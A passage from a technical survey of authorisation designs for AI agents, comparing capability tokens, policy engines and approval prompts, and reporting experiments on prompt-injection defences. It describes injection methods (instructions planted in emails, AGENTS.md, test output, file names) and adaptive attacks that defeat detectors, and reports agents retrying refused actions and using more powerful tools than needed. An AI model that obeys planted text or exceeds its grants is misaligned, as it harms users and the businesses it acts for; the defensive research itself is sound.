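However, the survey dropped two criteria on which capabilities would have done well. These were combining authority from several sources, which every capability system can do, and working offline, which needed a separate answer for each stage of a grant's life. The verdicts come from reading specifications and some of the software that implements them, not from attacking running systems, so they show what each design provides for. A careless implementation could still fail.

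### The case for the older models

An auditor who wants to know who can refund orders at shop B can read the access list, if the shop uses one. AuthZEN's search function can query a policy engine for the same information, though it can also reveal sensitive relationships to anyone allowed to use it. A capability verifier can't list everyone with access, because an agent can sign a grant for a helper without telling anyone, and the verifier receives the grant only when the helper presents it.

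Companies can narrow this gap by requiring agents to record delegations in a registry, such as the one KYA-OS uses. But a list of authorised callers is also less complete than it looks, because it includes the support agent but not the strangers who can influence the agent by email.

Central policies are also easier to change. Suppose fraud rises and the owner wants to cut the limit from €50 to €30 for every agent. With Cedar, an administrator adds one "forbid" rule, and the engine applies it to the next request. Engines on other machines apply it once they refresh their copies. With capabilities alone, the owner would have to withdraw every €50 token and issue new ones. If the payment service also has its own rules, it can apply the lower limit at once without replacing the tokens.

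The older models need more administration when agents come and go quickly. Deville imagines a company where 100 employees each use three AI products, and each product creates ten agents a day for each employee, for a total of 3,000 agents a day. An administrator could automate the creation of 3,000 accounts a day or let the agents share their users' accounts. Sharing is easier, but it causes the same problems with logs and revocation as pasting one agent's token into another's prompt. With capabilities, a parent agent can sign a grant for each new agent's key, and nobody has to create an account.

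The most practical argument for the older models is that companies already use them. Identity providers support OAuth, administrators know how to run it, and years of attacks have produced detailed security guidance. That experience doesn't guarantee correct use, as the flaws in all 119 OAuth servers show. But the UCAN and zCap specifications are unfinished, and a company that adopts capabilities today has to write and test more of the security code itself.

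### Using all three together

Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining the systems. A credential identifies the operator, a capability carries the authority, and a policy engine evaluates the conditions. In the refund example, this could work as follows:

1. At 09:00 the agent presents a verifiable credential showing that Example Retail Ltd operates it.
2. The owner's policy engine decides what an agent from that company may have. The authorisation service then signs a capability token for refunds at shop A, with the usual limits.
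3. The agent can sign narrower grants for sub-agents without contacting the service.
4. At 15:00 the verifier receives a signed request. It checks the delegation chain, the key and whether the request lies within every grant.
5. If these checks pass, the verifier asks its own policy engine about current conditions, such as whether the courier's records show that the parcel is late.
6. The refund runs only if the engine also agrees.

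Let $G_1$ to $G_n$ be the sets of effects that the grants in the chain allow, and let $P$ be the set that the policy allows at that moment. The verifier then allows only

$$G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n \cap P.$$

The policy can remove effects from this set but can't add any, so a policy engine that is vulnerable to confused deputies on its own does no harm here. Even if its rules let the support agent make refunds in both shops, the request for order 5521 fails in the fourth step, before the verifier consults the engine.

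The engine in turn catches undeserved refunds that the grant allows, such as one on order 3108 if the courier's records show that the parcel arrived on time. If the parcel was late, the refund goes through even though an attacker prompted it, and the customer gets money that the shop's rules permit.

Lee and Lee prefer to keep all authority in one policy engine, because two components that both make decisions can disagree. In the combined design, a disagreement leads to a refusal, so it may delay a genuine refund but can't authorise one that either component forbids. The owner still has to maintain two sets of rules and has two places to check when a refund fails. The verifier must also be able to reach its policy engine or run a copy of it.

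Diaconu and colleagues propose a version that keeps OAuth. Each agent is identified by a web address, where an authorisation server finds the agent's description and verifiable credentials. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's permissions are limited to the overlap of several sets, including what the first agent may delegate, what it actually delegated, and what the second agent's own credential permits. The credential requirement stops an agent from receiving a powerful permission that nobody has vetted it for. But a new helper also needs a suitable credential before it can do anything, whereas a zCap or UCAN holder can delegate to any key.

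No two of the surveyed systems yet interoperate through a common standard. Zagidulin and Caballero think the most valuable missing piece is a shared vocabulary for limits, because an agent that writes "at most €20" into a grant needs a verifier at another company to understand it. Until one exists, each service can publish its own vocabulary in its usage instructions.

Some practitioners reportedly write limits in ordinary language and have a language model interpret them. They say this works surprisingly well. The owner could then write "refund only customers with a genuine complaint", which no fixed vocabulary can express. But the model would have to read the complaint, which could contain text planted to mislead it.

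## Who decides what to grant, and how narrow can the grant be?

The subset check enforces whatever the grant contains, so the protection depends on who chose the limits and what they knew. If the owner of shop A types a refund limit of €5,000 instead of €50 and leaves out the limit on the total, the verifier will approve a €900 refund, and every signature will be valid.

The operator, who runs the agent, can write the limits in advance. A user can consent to them when a task needs them, for example when connecting an agent to a mailbox. A language model can propose limits from a description of the task, and fixed code then validates the proposal.

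Rules written in advance are predictable, but they suit some tasks badly. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that permission to send email is right for the task "email Alice an update", but for "summarize unread emails" it gives an attacker a way to send the user's messages to a stranger. The main reason to involve a model is that a policy wide enough for every task blocks few attacks, and nobody can write a separate policy by hand for every request a user might make.

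### When planted text can shape the grant

Suppose the support agent first reads its email and then requests whatever grant the job seems to need. The hidden note about order 5521 leads the model to request permission for a €900 refund at shop B. If the authorisation service signs that grant, the refund call will match it. The check then won't stop the refund, because the attacker has influenced both the grant and the call.

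Mellafe Zuvic considers it circular to let a model's output shape the policy that constrains it, and excludes model output from the policy. In ScopeGate, the operator lists the tools, the permitted values for sensitive arguments and a ceiling on payments, all of which stay fixed for the whole conversation. A model also may not help draft the policy beforehand or supply data for it. If an agent maintained a shop's list of approved payout accounts, for example, an attacker could get an account added and use it later.

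This rule also protects against a model tampered with during training, since such a model never touches the policy. But it is strict enough that the owner couldn't use a coding assistant to draft the policy, even with a person reviewing every line.

Bouras and colleagues let a model propose the limits in CapScope, but control what it has read by then:

1. Before the agent opens a file or runs a command, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It doesn't receive their contents.
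2. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need.
3. Host code validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. It also sets the main agent's own permissions, which may be read-only.
4. The host freezes the ceiling for the session. The next session starts from nothing.

For a request to fix failing login tests, the ceiling on permissions might allow the agents to read the project, write under `src/` and run the tests. A comment planted in a source file can still lead an agent to attempt something else, but it can't raise the ceiling, which was set before the agent read the file.

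But file names are also text, and anyone who contributes to a project can choose them. A file called `allow-writes-to-deploy-folder.md` would reach the model before the freeze. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names, so their results don't show whether the preflight step resists them.

A smaller version of the circularity remains below the ceiling, because the main agent chooses permissions for its sub-agents after it has started reading the project, and planted text can influence that choice. Bouras and colleagues give this as one explanation for the few attacks that still succeeded. The other is that some grants were wider than the subtask needed, such as permission to write to a whole folder instead of one file.

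The two approaches can be combined. The shop's owner could write the €50 and €200 limits by hand and let a model propose something narrower for each email. Even a hijacked proposal could then allow no more than the owner's limits.

### Progent: a model drafts, a solver compares

CapScope's frozen ceiling is a problem when an agent can't know at the start what it will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week" says. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, and it permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent also needs to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.

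Progent has a model update the policy as such information arrives. Because this model reads untrusted text, a solver checks whether each new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, much as Cedar's analyser does. If so, the update narrows the policy and takes effect at once. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval.

Adding the Slack tools is an expansion. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, restricting messages to the recipient "alice" is a narrowing. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion and holds it for approval.

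The solver cannot distinguish Alice's request from the attacker's, because both arrive by email and both require new permissions, so the approver has to. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions, though an update that leaves the policy unchanged counts as a narrowing. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even when Progent approved every expansion automatically. The solver could not block anything then, so the improvement came from the model writing good policies despite the planted text. With a human reviewer, attack success fell to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer alert to security risks.

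An operator can also add fixed "generic" rules that apply to every task. Progent passes any call that these rules neither allow nor forbid to the generated policy. If the operator writes "allow refunds up to €50", a €900 refund matches no generic rule, so the generated policy could still allow it. To rule that out, the operator has to write "forbid refunds above €50". Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the generic rules do, but their algorithm guarantees this only for calls that the generic rules explicitly forbid.

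### MiniScope: calculating the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. Services such as Gmail divide access into OAuth scopes, each of which unlocks a set of methods (operations the service offers). MiniScope takes these sets from the services' public documentation and treats one scope as broader than another if it unlocks all the same methods and more.

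When an agent submits a plan, MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the set includes scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The solver then minimises

$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v,$$

on condition that at least one chosen scope covers each method in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it unlocks.

It might seem enough to choose the narrowest scope for each method separately, but that can give a worse result. Suppose the support agent needs to fetch one order and one customer record, and the shop's software offers these scopes:

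| Scope | Methods it unlocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **orders.read** | get order, list orders | 2 |
| **customers.read** | get customer, list customers | 2 |
| **support.read** | get order, get customer, get message | 3 |

Choosing a scope for each method separately gives the first two scopes, with a total weight of 4. The solver chooses `support.read`, with a weight of 3. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are covered by more than one scope.

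Yet `support.read` also gives access to customers' private messages, which the owner might consider worse to expose than a list of orders. Counting the methods a scope unlocks doesn't account for what data they expose. In MiniScope's ranking of Google Calendar's scopes, permission to read events counts as narrower than permission to read only public events, because the first unlocks fewer methods. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the method count with another measure, but someone has to choose that measure.

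*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be just sufficient for a task without either containing the other. In that case there is no single "least privilege", and a cost model can rank the two only by giving less weight to one permission's excess than to the other's.

The solver still chose narrower scopes than the models Zhu and colleagues tested. GPT-5's scopes allowed 3% to 12% more methods than the solver's, depending on the type of task, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 28% to 119% more. Newer models might do better, but the solver adds only 1% to 6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six configurations with more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The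 extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although it was advertised as read-only.

MiniScope finds the smallest permission that covers the plan, but the agent writes the plan. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail. Only the user can then stop the deletion, by noticing that a reply shouldn't need full access. The user can refuse a permission or allow it once, for the session or always. If they have already chosen "always" for that permission, no prompt appears.

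### The cost of getting the width wrong

An owner can narrow a grant in several ways at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels, which the table applies to the shop.

| Level | What the grant limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool inventory** | which tools the agent can see | refunds and order lookup, but not payout settings |
| **Invocation** | whether the current step needs the tool | no refund while the agent is only sorting email |
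| **Argument** | the values in the call | orders of shop A, at most €50 |
| **Data** | how much a tool returns to the model | delivery status without the home address |
| **Delegation** | what a sub-agent receives | refunds of at most €20 |

Organisations tend to grant too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Agents also use the excess. In 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have sufficed, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful one more than 30% of the time. Agents can do this without any attacker involved, and a hijacked agent could use the same spare permissions to do deliberate harm.

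A grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work. In 2 of CapScope's 75 test runs, the preflight model left out permission to write the file that needed repair, and the repair failed. Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated policies often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. Their own system, AgentCap, accepts any value for a protected argument, such as a payment's recipient, if it appears in a source that the policy marks as trusted. This avoids guessing the value in advance, but someone has to mark the sources correctly. Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap used unprotected arguments or unlabelled fields.

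Somebody will report a missing permission because it causes a failure, but an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed for years. An operator who only responds to complaints will therefore keep widening the grants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a system by its false refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

### A permission that no agent could obtain

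Some mistakes come from rules that are reasonable separately but conflict when combined. AgentCap's policies can require an agent to hold one capability before it receives another, and can forbid it from holding certain capabilities together. A static analyser checks the policy for conflicts between these rules before any agent runs.

Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities. It checked all 28 possible pairs, six of which the policy prohibited, and found that no agent could ever obtain `delete_customer` because its prerequisites conflicted with the rules on combinations. For example, a policy might require an agent to have permission to read a customer's record before it can get permission to delete it, but also forbid holding both permissions. The system would then refuse every request to delete a customer.

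Tests that only try attacks would never reveal this fault, because any attack that needs a permission nobody can obtain will fail. The analyser can also detect the opposite fault, a combination of permissions that lets an agent read sensitive data and send messages outside. It found none in this policy. Suresh and Gao then corrected a similar conflict in a banking policy, and the analyser confirmed that an agent could obtain the permissions for all six declared workflows.

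The analyser needs those workflows because it cannot otherwise determine which tasks are legitimate. It can find rules that contradict each other or the declared workflows, but it would not detect a €5,000 limit that should have been €50.

### Approval prompts and tired users

When an agent needs more access, Progent and MiniScope both rely on a person to approve it, and CapScope can do the same. This works only if people read what they approve. Bouras and colleagues treat the user's approval as a new grant from a trusted source, which the model cannot give itself. They switched user approval off in their tests.

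Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users can avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to maintain, or by switching the prompts off, which is usually unsafe.

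Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax reports that when human testers were shown 1,053 dangerous commands, they stopped only 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

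Anthropic used this evidence to justify replacing manual review with the classifier as the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and it is no substitute for a fixed limit. But if it can only refuse calls that a grant would otherwise permit, its mistakes cannot widen the grant.

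Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than security. Still, the contrast between plans and prompts is a reason to ask the shop's owner to approve one clear grant at 09:00 instead of forty separate refunds during the day.

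Coarser permissions also reduce the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. One simulated user faced four times as many prompts when each method needed its own approval. But a coarse permission to send email covers every recipient, so MiniScope cannot stop a hijacked agent that has this permission from emailing a stranger.

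### What Singapore recommends

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations deploying agents set boundaries at the planning stage, for example by limiting an agent's access to tools and outside systems. It distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A capability limits only the range of actions, so the support agent may choose which customers to refund as long as it stays within €200. IMDA notes that when several agents work together, an organisation can set each one's tools and permissions separately.

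According to Kroehl's summary, the framework's more detailed advice is to limit the scope of permissions and grant them only for a set time or session. Agents should start with the least privilege they need and have an explicit way to request more. An agent's permissions should stay within those of the person who authorises it, so a manager who can refund at most €30 could not give an agent a €50 limit.

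IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee large numbers of agents. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Its suggestions include monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate could mean that the requests are safe or that nobody is reading them. An organisation could find out by mixing test requests that a reviewer should refuse with the real ones, and disabling the actions in the test requests.

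## How well do these checks contain hijacked agents in experiments?

Researchers test these checks by planting instructions in material that an agent reads and then checking whether the attack had its intended effect. Many use AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks and attacks. In AgentDojo, the agent does ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. A program then inspects the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The version that Suresh and Gao used to test AgentCap has 97 user tasks and 949 attacks.

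InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks. According to *NOMOS* (2026), they involve 17 tools that users need and 62 that attackers want. Ma, Li and colleagues point out in *AutoDojo* (2026) that InjecAgent is less realistic than AgentDojo, because the agent responds to prepared text instead of working through a whole job.

An attack success rate means little without the share of harmless jobs that the agent completes, because a check that refused every call would stop every attack.

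### Tool lists and argument checks

Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit have only tool gating by default. LlamaIndex looks up the tool's name and runs the tool with whatever values the model wrote. If the name doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model a "not found" message and doesn't raise a security alert. LangChain lets developers attach functions that observe each call, but these are not a mandatory veto. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a restricted key, but within those limits the model supplies the amount, the customer and the payment reference.

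Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much each stricter check adds. They gave two small open models 13 tasks and 12 tools, and ran 156 attacks against each defence. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defence | Model wrote the attacker's call | Attack succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
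| **None** | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| **List of allowed tools** | 88% | 67% | 99% |
| **Simple argument checks** | 81% | 21% | 100% |
| **Hardened argument checks** | 81% | 22% | 95% |
| **Capabilities for the task, plus a rule on confidential data** | 84% | 8% | 99% |

Attacks fooled the model about equally often under each of these checks, so the checks caused the fall in successful attacks. All the attacks that succeeded despite the capabilities came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The attacker made it write a false report, using a tool that the task required.

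The simple and hardened argument checks did equally well because the attacks' arguments were not disguised. Aljumaily and colleagues also prepared 33 working attack calls, many disguised with methods such as indirect file paths and extra recipients. The tool list would have admitted 27 of them, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the capabilities 1.

With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the capabilities even raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 50% to 71%, because without them the model often made unauthorised calls with no attacker prompting it.

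ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own argument checker, refused all 48 altered calls in a prepared set. The alterations included look-alike letters, wrong data types and misspelled tool names. In a harder test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused the 29 unauthorised calls the model produced and allowed the 2 harmless ones. The other 9 were malformed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 calls in a separate harmless set.

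In a mock payment service, the Latin American model Latam-GPT tried to redirect a merchant's payouts in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. This was almost certain to happen because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list. The result confirms that the code works, but the tests with prepared calls and the attacking model are better evidence of how hard ScopeGate is to bypass.

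Mellafe Zuvic's attack rates for models count how often a model writes an unauthorised call, which the test software never carries out. On average, 12 cheaper models wrote such a call in 60% of trials and 15 flagship models did so in 19%. The rates depended heavily on the attack's wording. GLM-4.7's rose from 28% to 100% when the planted text presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. These rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's, which count only attacks that reach their goal.

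### Why agents need separate grants

Bouras and colleagues tested whether giving each agent its own grant helps. In their experiment, four agents repair one bug in a small Python project. An orchestrator plans the work, a runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again. The attacker instructs an agent to run a utility in the project or write to a file. Either action could be legitimate in another job, but this repair doesn't need it. A successful attack leaves a marker on the disk that no normal repair creates.

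Bouras and colleagues planted the instruction in five places: the README, a file called `AGENTS.md` that agent software loads automatically, a skill file, a comment in the source code, and the output of the tests. They tested each placement in five projects at four levels of protection, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used qwen3.5-flash.

| Protection | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
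|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| **Fixed list of forbidden actions** | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| **One policy for the task, shared by all agents** | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| **CapScope, with a separate grant for each agent** | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference. It forbade familiar dangerous actions, such as deleting whole folders or opening password files, but the attacks used ordinary actions it didn't mention.

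The shared policy failed for a different reason. If the runner needs the permissions $G_r$ and the patcher needs $G_p$, a policy that treats them alike must give both $G_r \cup G_p$. Suppose the test output contains a note saying that a signing key has changed and that the runner should write the new one to `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker chose that key and could use it to forge logins. The patcher has to edit files under `src/` to make the repair, so the shared policy lets the runner edit them too. Tightening the policy to block the runner's edit would also block the patcher's repair. With CapScope, the runner may read and run tests but has no permission to write, so the host refuses the edit.

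According to the logs, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs under CapScope, but the check blocked all but three of these attempts. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, where 11 of 15 had succeeded under the shared policy. The orchestrator normally reads `AGENTS.md`, the README and the skill files, so text planted in any of them can influence the grants it chooses for the other agents. No attack through the README or skill files succeeded under CapScope, but with 15 runs per location, the difference could be due to chance.

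CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because five runs hit the 15-minute limit. The median was 208 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the agent tried the forbidden action more than once, and each refusal led to another round with the model. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a person who rejected the first attempt could end such a loop, but didn't test this.

Apart from the two repairs that failed for lack of a permission, two failed because the runner worked out the right edit but the edit never reached the patcher. Another three passed their tests but had run out of time.

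The gap between 33 and 3 successful attacks is too large to be luck, but it comes from five tiny projects and one model. Larger jobs, such as moving a project to a new library, would probably need wider grants and more exceptions. Separate grants also help less when one agent must both read untrusted text and hold the permission the attacker wants. The shop's support agent does both, because it has to read customers' emails to decide on refunds.

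### Checking where an argument came from

AgentCap addresses that problem by checking the origin of sensitive values. Its policy engine issues a token for a call only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in quarantine because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the capability.
3. Every protected argument has an acceptable origin.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares for the call.
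5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds the other capabilities that this one requires.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

In the sample banking policy, a token to send money works once, expires after 30 seconds and requires permission to read the balance. The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model writes it, and a hijacked model can falsely state that it is paying a bill. Suresh and Gao use it only to stop an agent from applying a token issued for one purpose to another.

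AgentCap applies the third condition by recording the source of each value. It refuses the call if a protected argument appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted.

Suppose the payment service can send a refund to any bank account, and the shop's owner trusts the account number in the order record but not the body of an email. An attacker plants a note with their own account number in an email, and the model copies the number into a refund call. AgentCap refuses the call because the number appears only in the email. It would allow a refund to the account in the order record, even if the email mentioned that account too. But it would also refuse a refund to an honest customer who emailed to say they had changed banks.

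The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Every refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and every normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.274 and AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens. This contains an agent that keeps probing for weaknesses, but it also lets an attacker disrupt honest work. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

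Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on both benchmarks with two models.

| | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo, GPT-4o** | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| **AgentDojo, GPT-5.4** | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| **InjecAgent, GPT-4o** | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| **InjecAgent, GPT-5.4** | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

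The 3.1-point loss on AgentDojo's harmless tasks is three tasks out of 97, and the 5.9-point loss on InjecAgent is three out of the 51 harmless tasks that Suresh and Gao built themselves. They ran each condition only once, so some of these differences could be noise, though the fall in attack success is far too large to be.

Both models worked behind the same frozen policy in each set of tasks, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded through arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it didn't label. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore show only that the attacks tested didn't get it to act in ways that exploit those gaps, and a different attack might still do so.

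AgentCap also did better than Progent. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent. When an attack was present, they completed 75% of the users' tasks under AgentCap and 60% under Progent. Suresh and Gao also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap. However, the comparison gave AgentCap an advantage, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while Progent's model had to write a policy as each task came up. They did finish AgentCap's policies before the tests and added no rules against particular attacks.

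Issuing a token takes about 67 microseconds and verifying one takes about 80. These times exclude any extra rounds with the model after a refusal, which can take far longer, as the CapScope results show.

### Hijacked agents that hold delegated authority

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarising a contract. They planted instructions in three places: tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. The attacker had one of three goals, which were to make an agent send data outside, give another agent extra authority, or continue after its grant was revoked. Combining the workflows, places and goals gives 45 attacks.

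DelegateGuard refused all 45 attacks and allowed 45 matching harmless actions. It also sorted test actions correctly for 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron. Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly call these conformance checks, because every attack asked for something outside the grant and any correct implementation would refuse it. The models' behaviour is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44.

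In longer conversations, Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. It completed all 45 harmless workflows. At least once, the model retried a forbidden transmission immediately after DelegateGuard refused it, so explaining a refusal isn't always enough to return a hijacked agent to its task.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. In one comment, it posted details of a secret vulnerability. DelegateGuard checks the label and the destination but not the content. When Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated their attacks on three further workflows with a public destination, 36 of 84 succeeded, but none did when they treated every destination as internal.

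Another experiment compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences on 26 attacks, most of which stayed within what the grant allowed. DelegateGuard and a plain list of allowed destinations both let through the same three attacks, all in code review. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every attack, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

On this test, capabilities did no better than the list. They did better in ten other cases, where an agent either acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten of these actions, which the list had allowed.

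### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Aljumaily and colleagues found that a prompt that marks untrusted text, combined with a detector of planted instructions, stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-7B without causing any harmless tasks to fail, while their capability check let 8% of attacks through. But a real attacker would rewrite the planted instructions until the detector missed them.

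Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test this. In AutoDojo, a second model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, guided only by whether earlier versions worked. The table shows four of their results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. PIGuard is a detector.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adapting attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
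| **None** | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| **PIGuard** | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| **Progent** | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| **CaMeL** | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

The adapting attack removed most of PIGuard's protection but mostly failed against Progent and CaMeL, which restrict what the agent can do. Across five models, it succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases against Progent and 0% to 1.8% against CaMeL. This evidence is valuable because Ma and colleagues built neither system. But their attacker had a small budget and didn't know which defence it faced, so someone with more time and knowledge might do better.

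Nobody has tested CapScope or AgentCap this way. Their checks don't depend on an attack's wording, so rewording it shouldn't affect them directly. An adapting attacker could still search for an argument that AgentCap doesn't protect, or for text that leads CapScope's orchestrator to issue a wider grant.

Strong models leave little for a defence to improve on. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tried 20 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking set on Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model carried out any of the attacks, even without a defence. The paper's gateway therefore couldn't lower the attack success rate, though it blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because its list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That one blocked payment accounts for the whole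 drop, so the test can't have included more than a handful of harmless tasks.

These numbers are only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can't steal money may still be able to stop the work. With an attack present and no defence, the same two models completed 60% (Gemini 3 Flash) and none (Fable 5) of the users' tasks.

### How much depends on the policy

In nearly all of these studies, the people who designed the check also wrote or generated the policy it enforced. A company that adopts the same check may write a worse policy. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Tran-Truong and colleagues left DelegateGuard unchanged but added a single outside web address to each grant, as a developer might do for convenience. The number of successful attacks rose from none to 30 out of 45. Other mistakes didn't weaken security but blocked legitimate work. For example, leaving out permission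 to transmit data blocked all 45 harmless actions.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a similar contrast for CoDA, a system that fixes its policy before the agent reads any planted text. With ideal policies, no attack succeeded in any of four sets of tasks, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. When a model chose the policies, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other scenarios.

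Policies that suit one set of tasks can also fail badly on another. Ma and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of the harmless tasks without a defence and 7% with Progent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure fell from 37% to 2%. They didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

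### What still gets through

Even a perfect check allows whatever the owner has granted, such as the false pressure report or an undeserved €45 refund on one of shop A's orders. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the worst case by replacing the model with a program that obeys the attacker completely and tries every attack in their collection. Their capability check still let attacks through in 23% of the runs. Those attacks used permitted tools to write false reports or put a malicious link in a permitted email. None reached the more dangerous tools, such as the one that changes machinery settings.

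In their simulation, asking a person to approve actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the remaining harm, whether this was added to the capabilities, the hardened argument checks or the list of allowed tools. With human approval alone, a hijacked agent that kept asking eventually got a dangerous action approved in every run. The simulated reviewer missed one bad request in ten at first, and more as the number of requests grew. Real reviewers may do better or worse. A fixed limit on the number of approvals per job helped, because the agent could no longer keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

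Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading customer records and posting on the shop's public page, can together let an agent leak data. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope doesn't try to prevent this. AgentCap's rule forbidding certain combinations helps only if no legitimate job needs both permissions.

Permitted programs such as `pytest` can get around a check, and so can the agent's own software. Kodathala connected two agent systems to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, and the gateway never received a request. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to store passwords and keys only on the gateway, so tools that bypass it have nothing to log in with.

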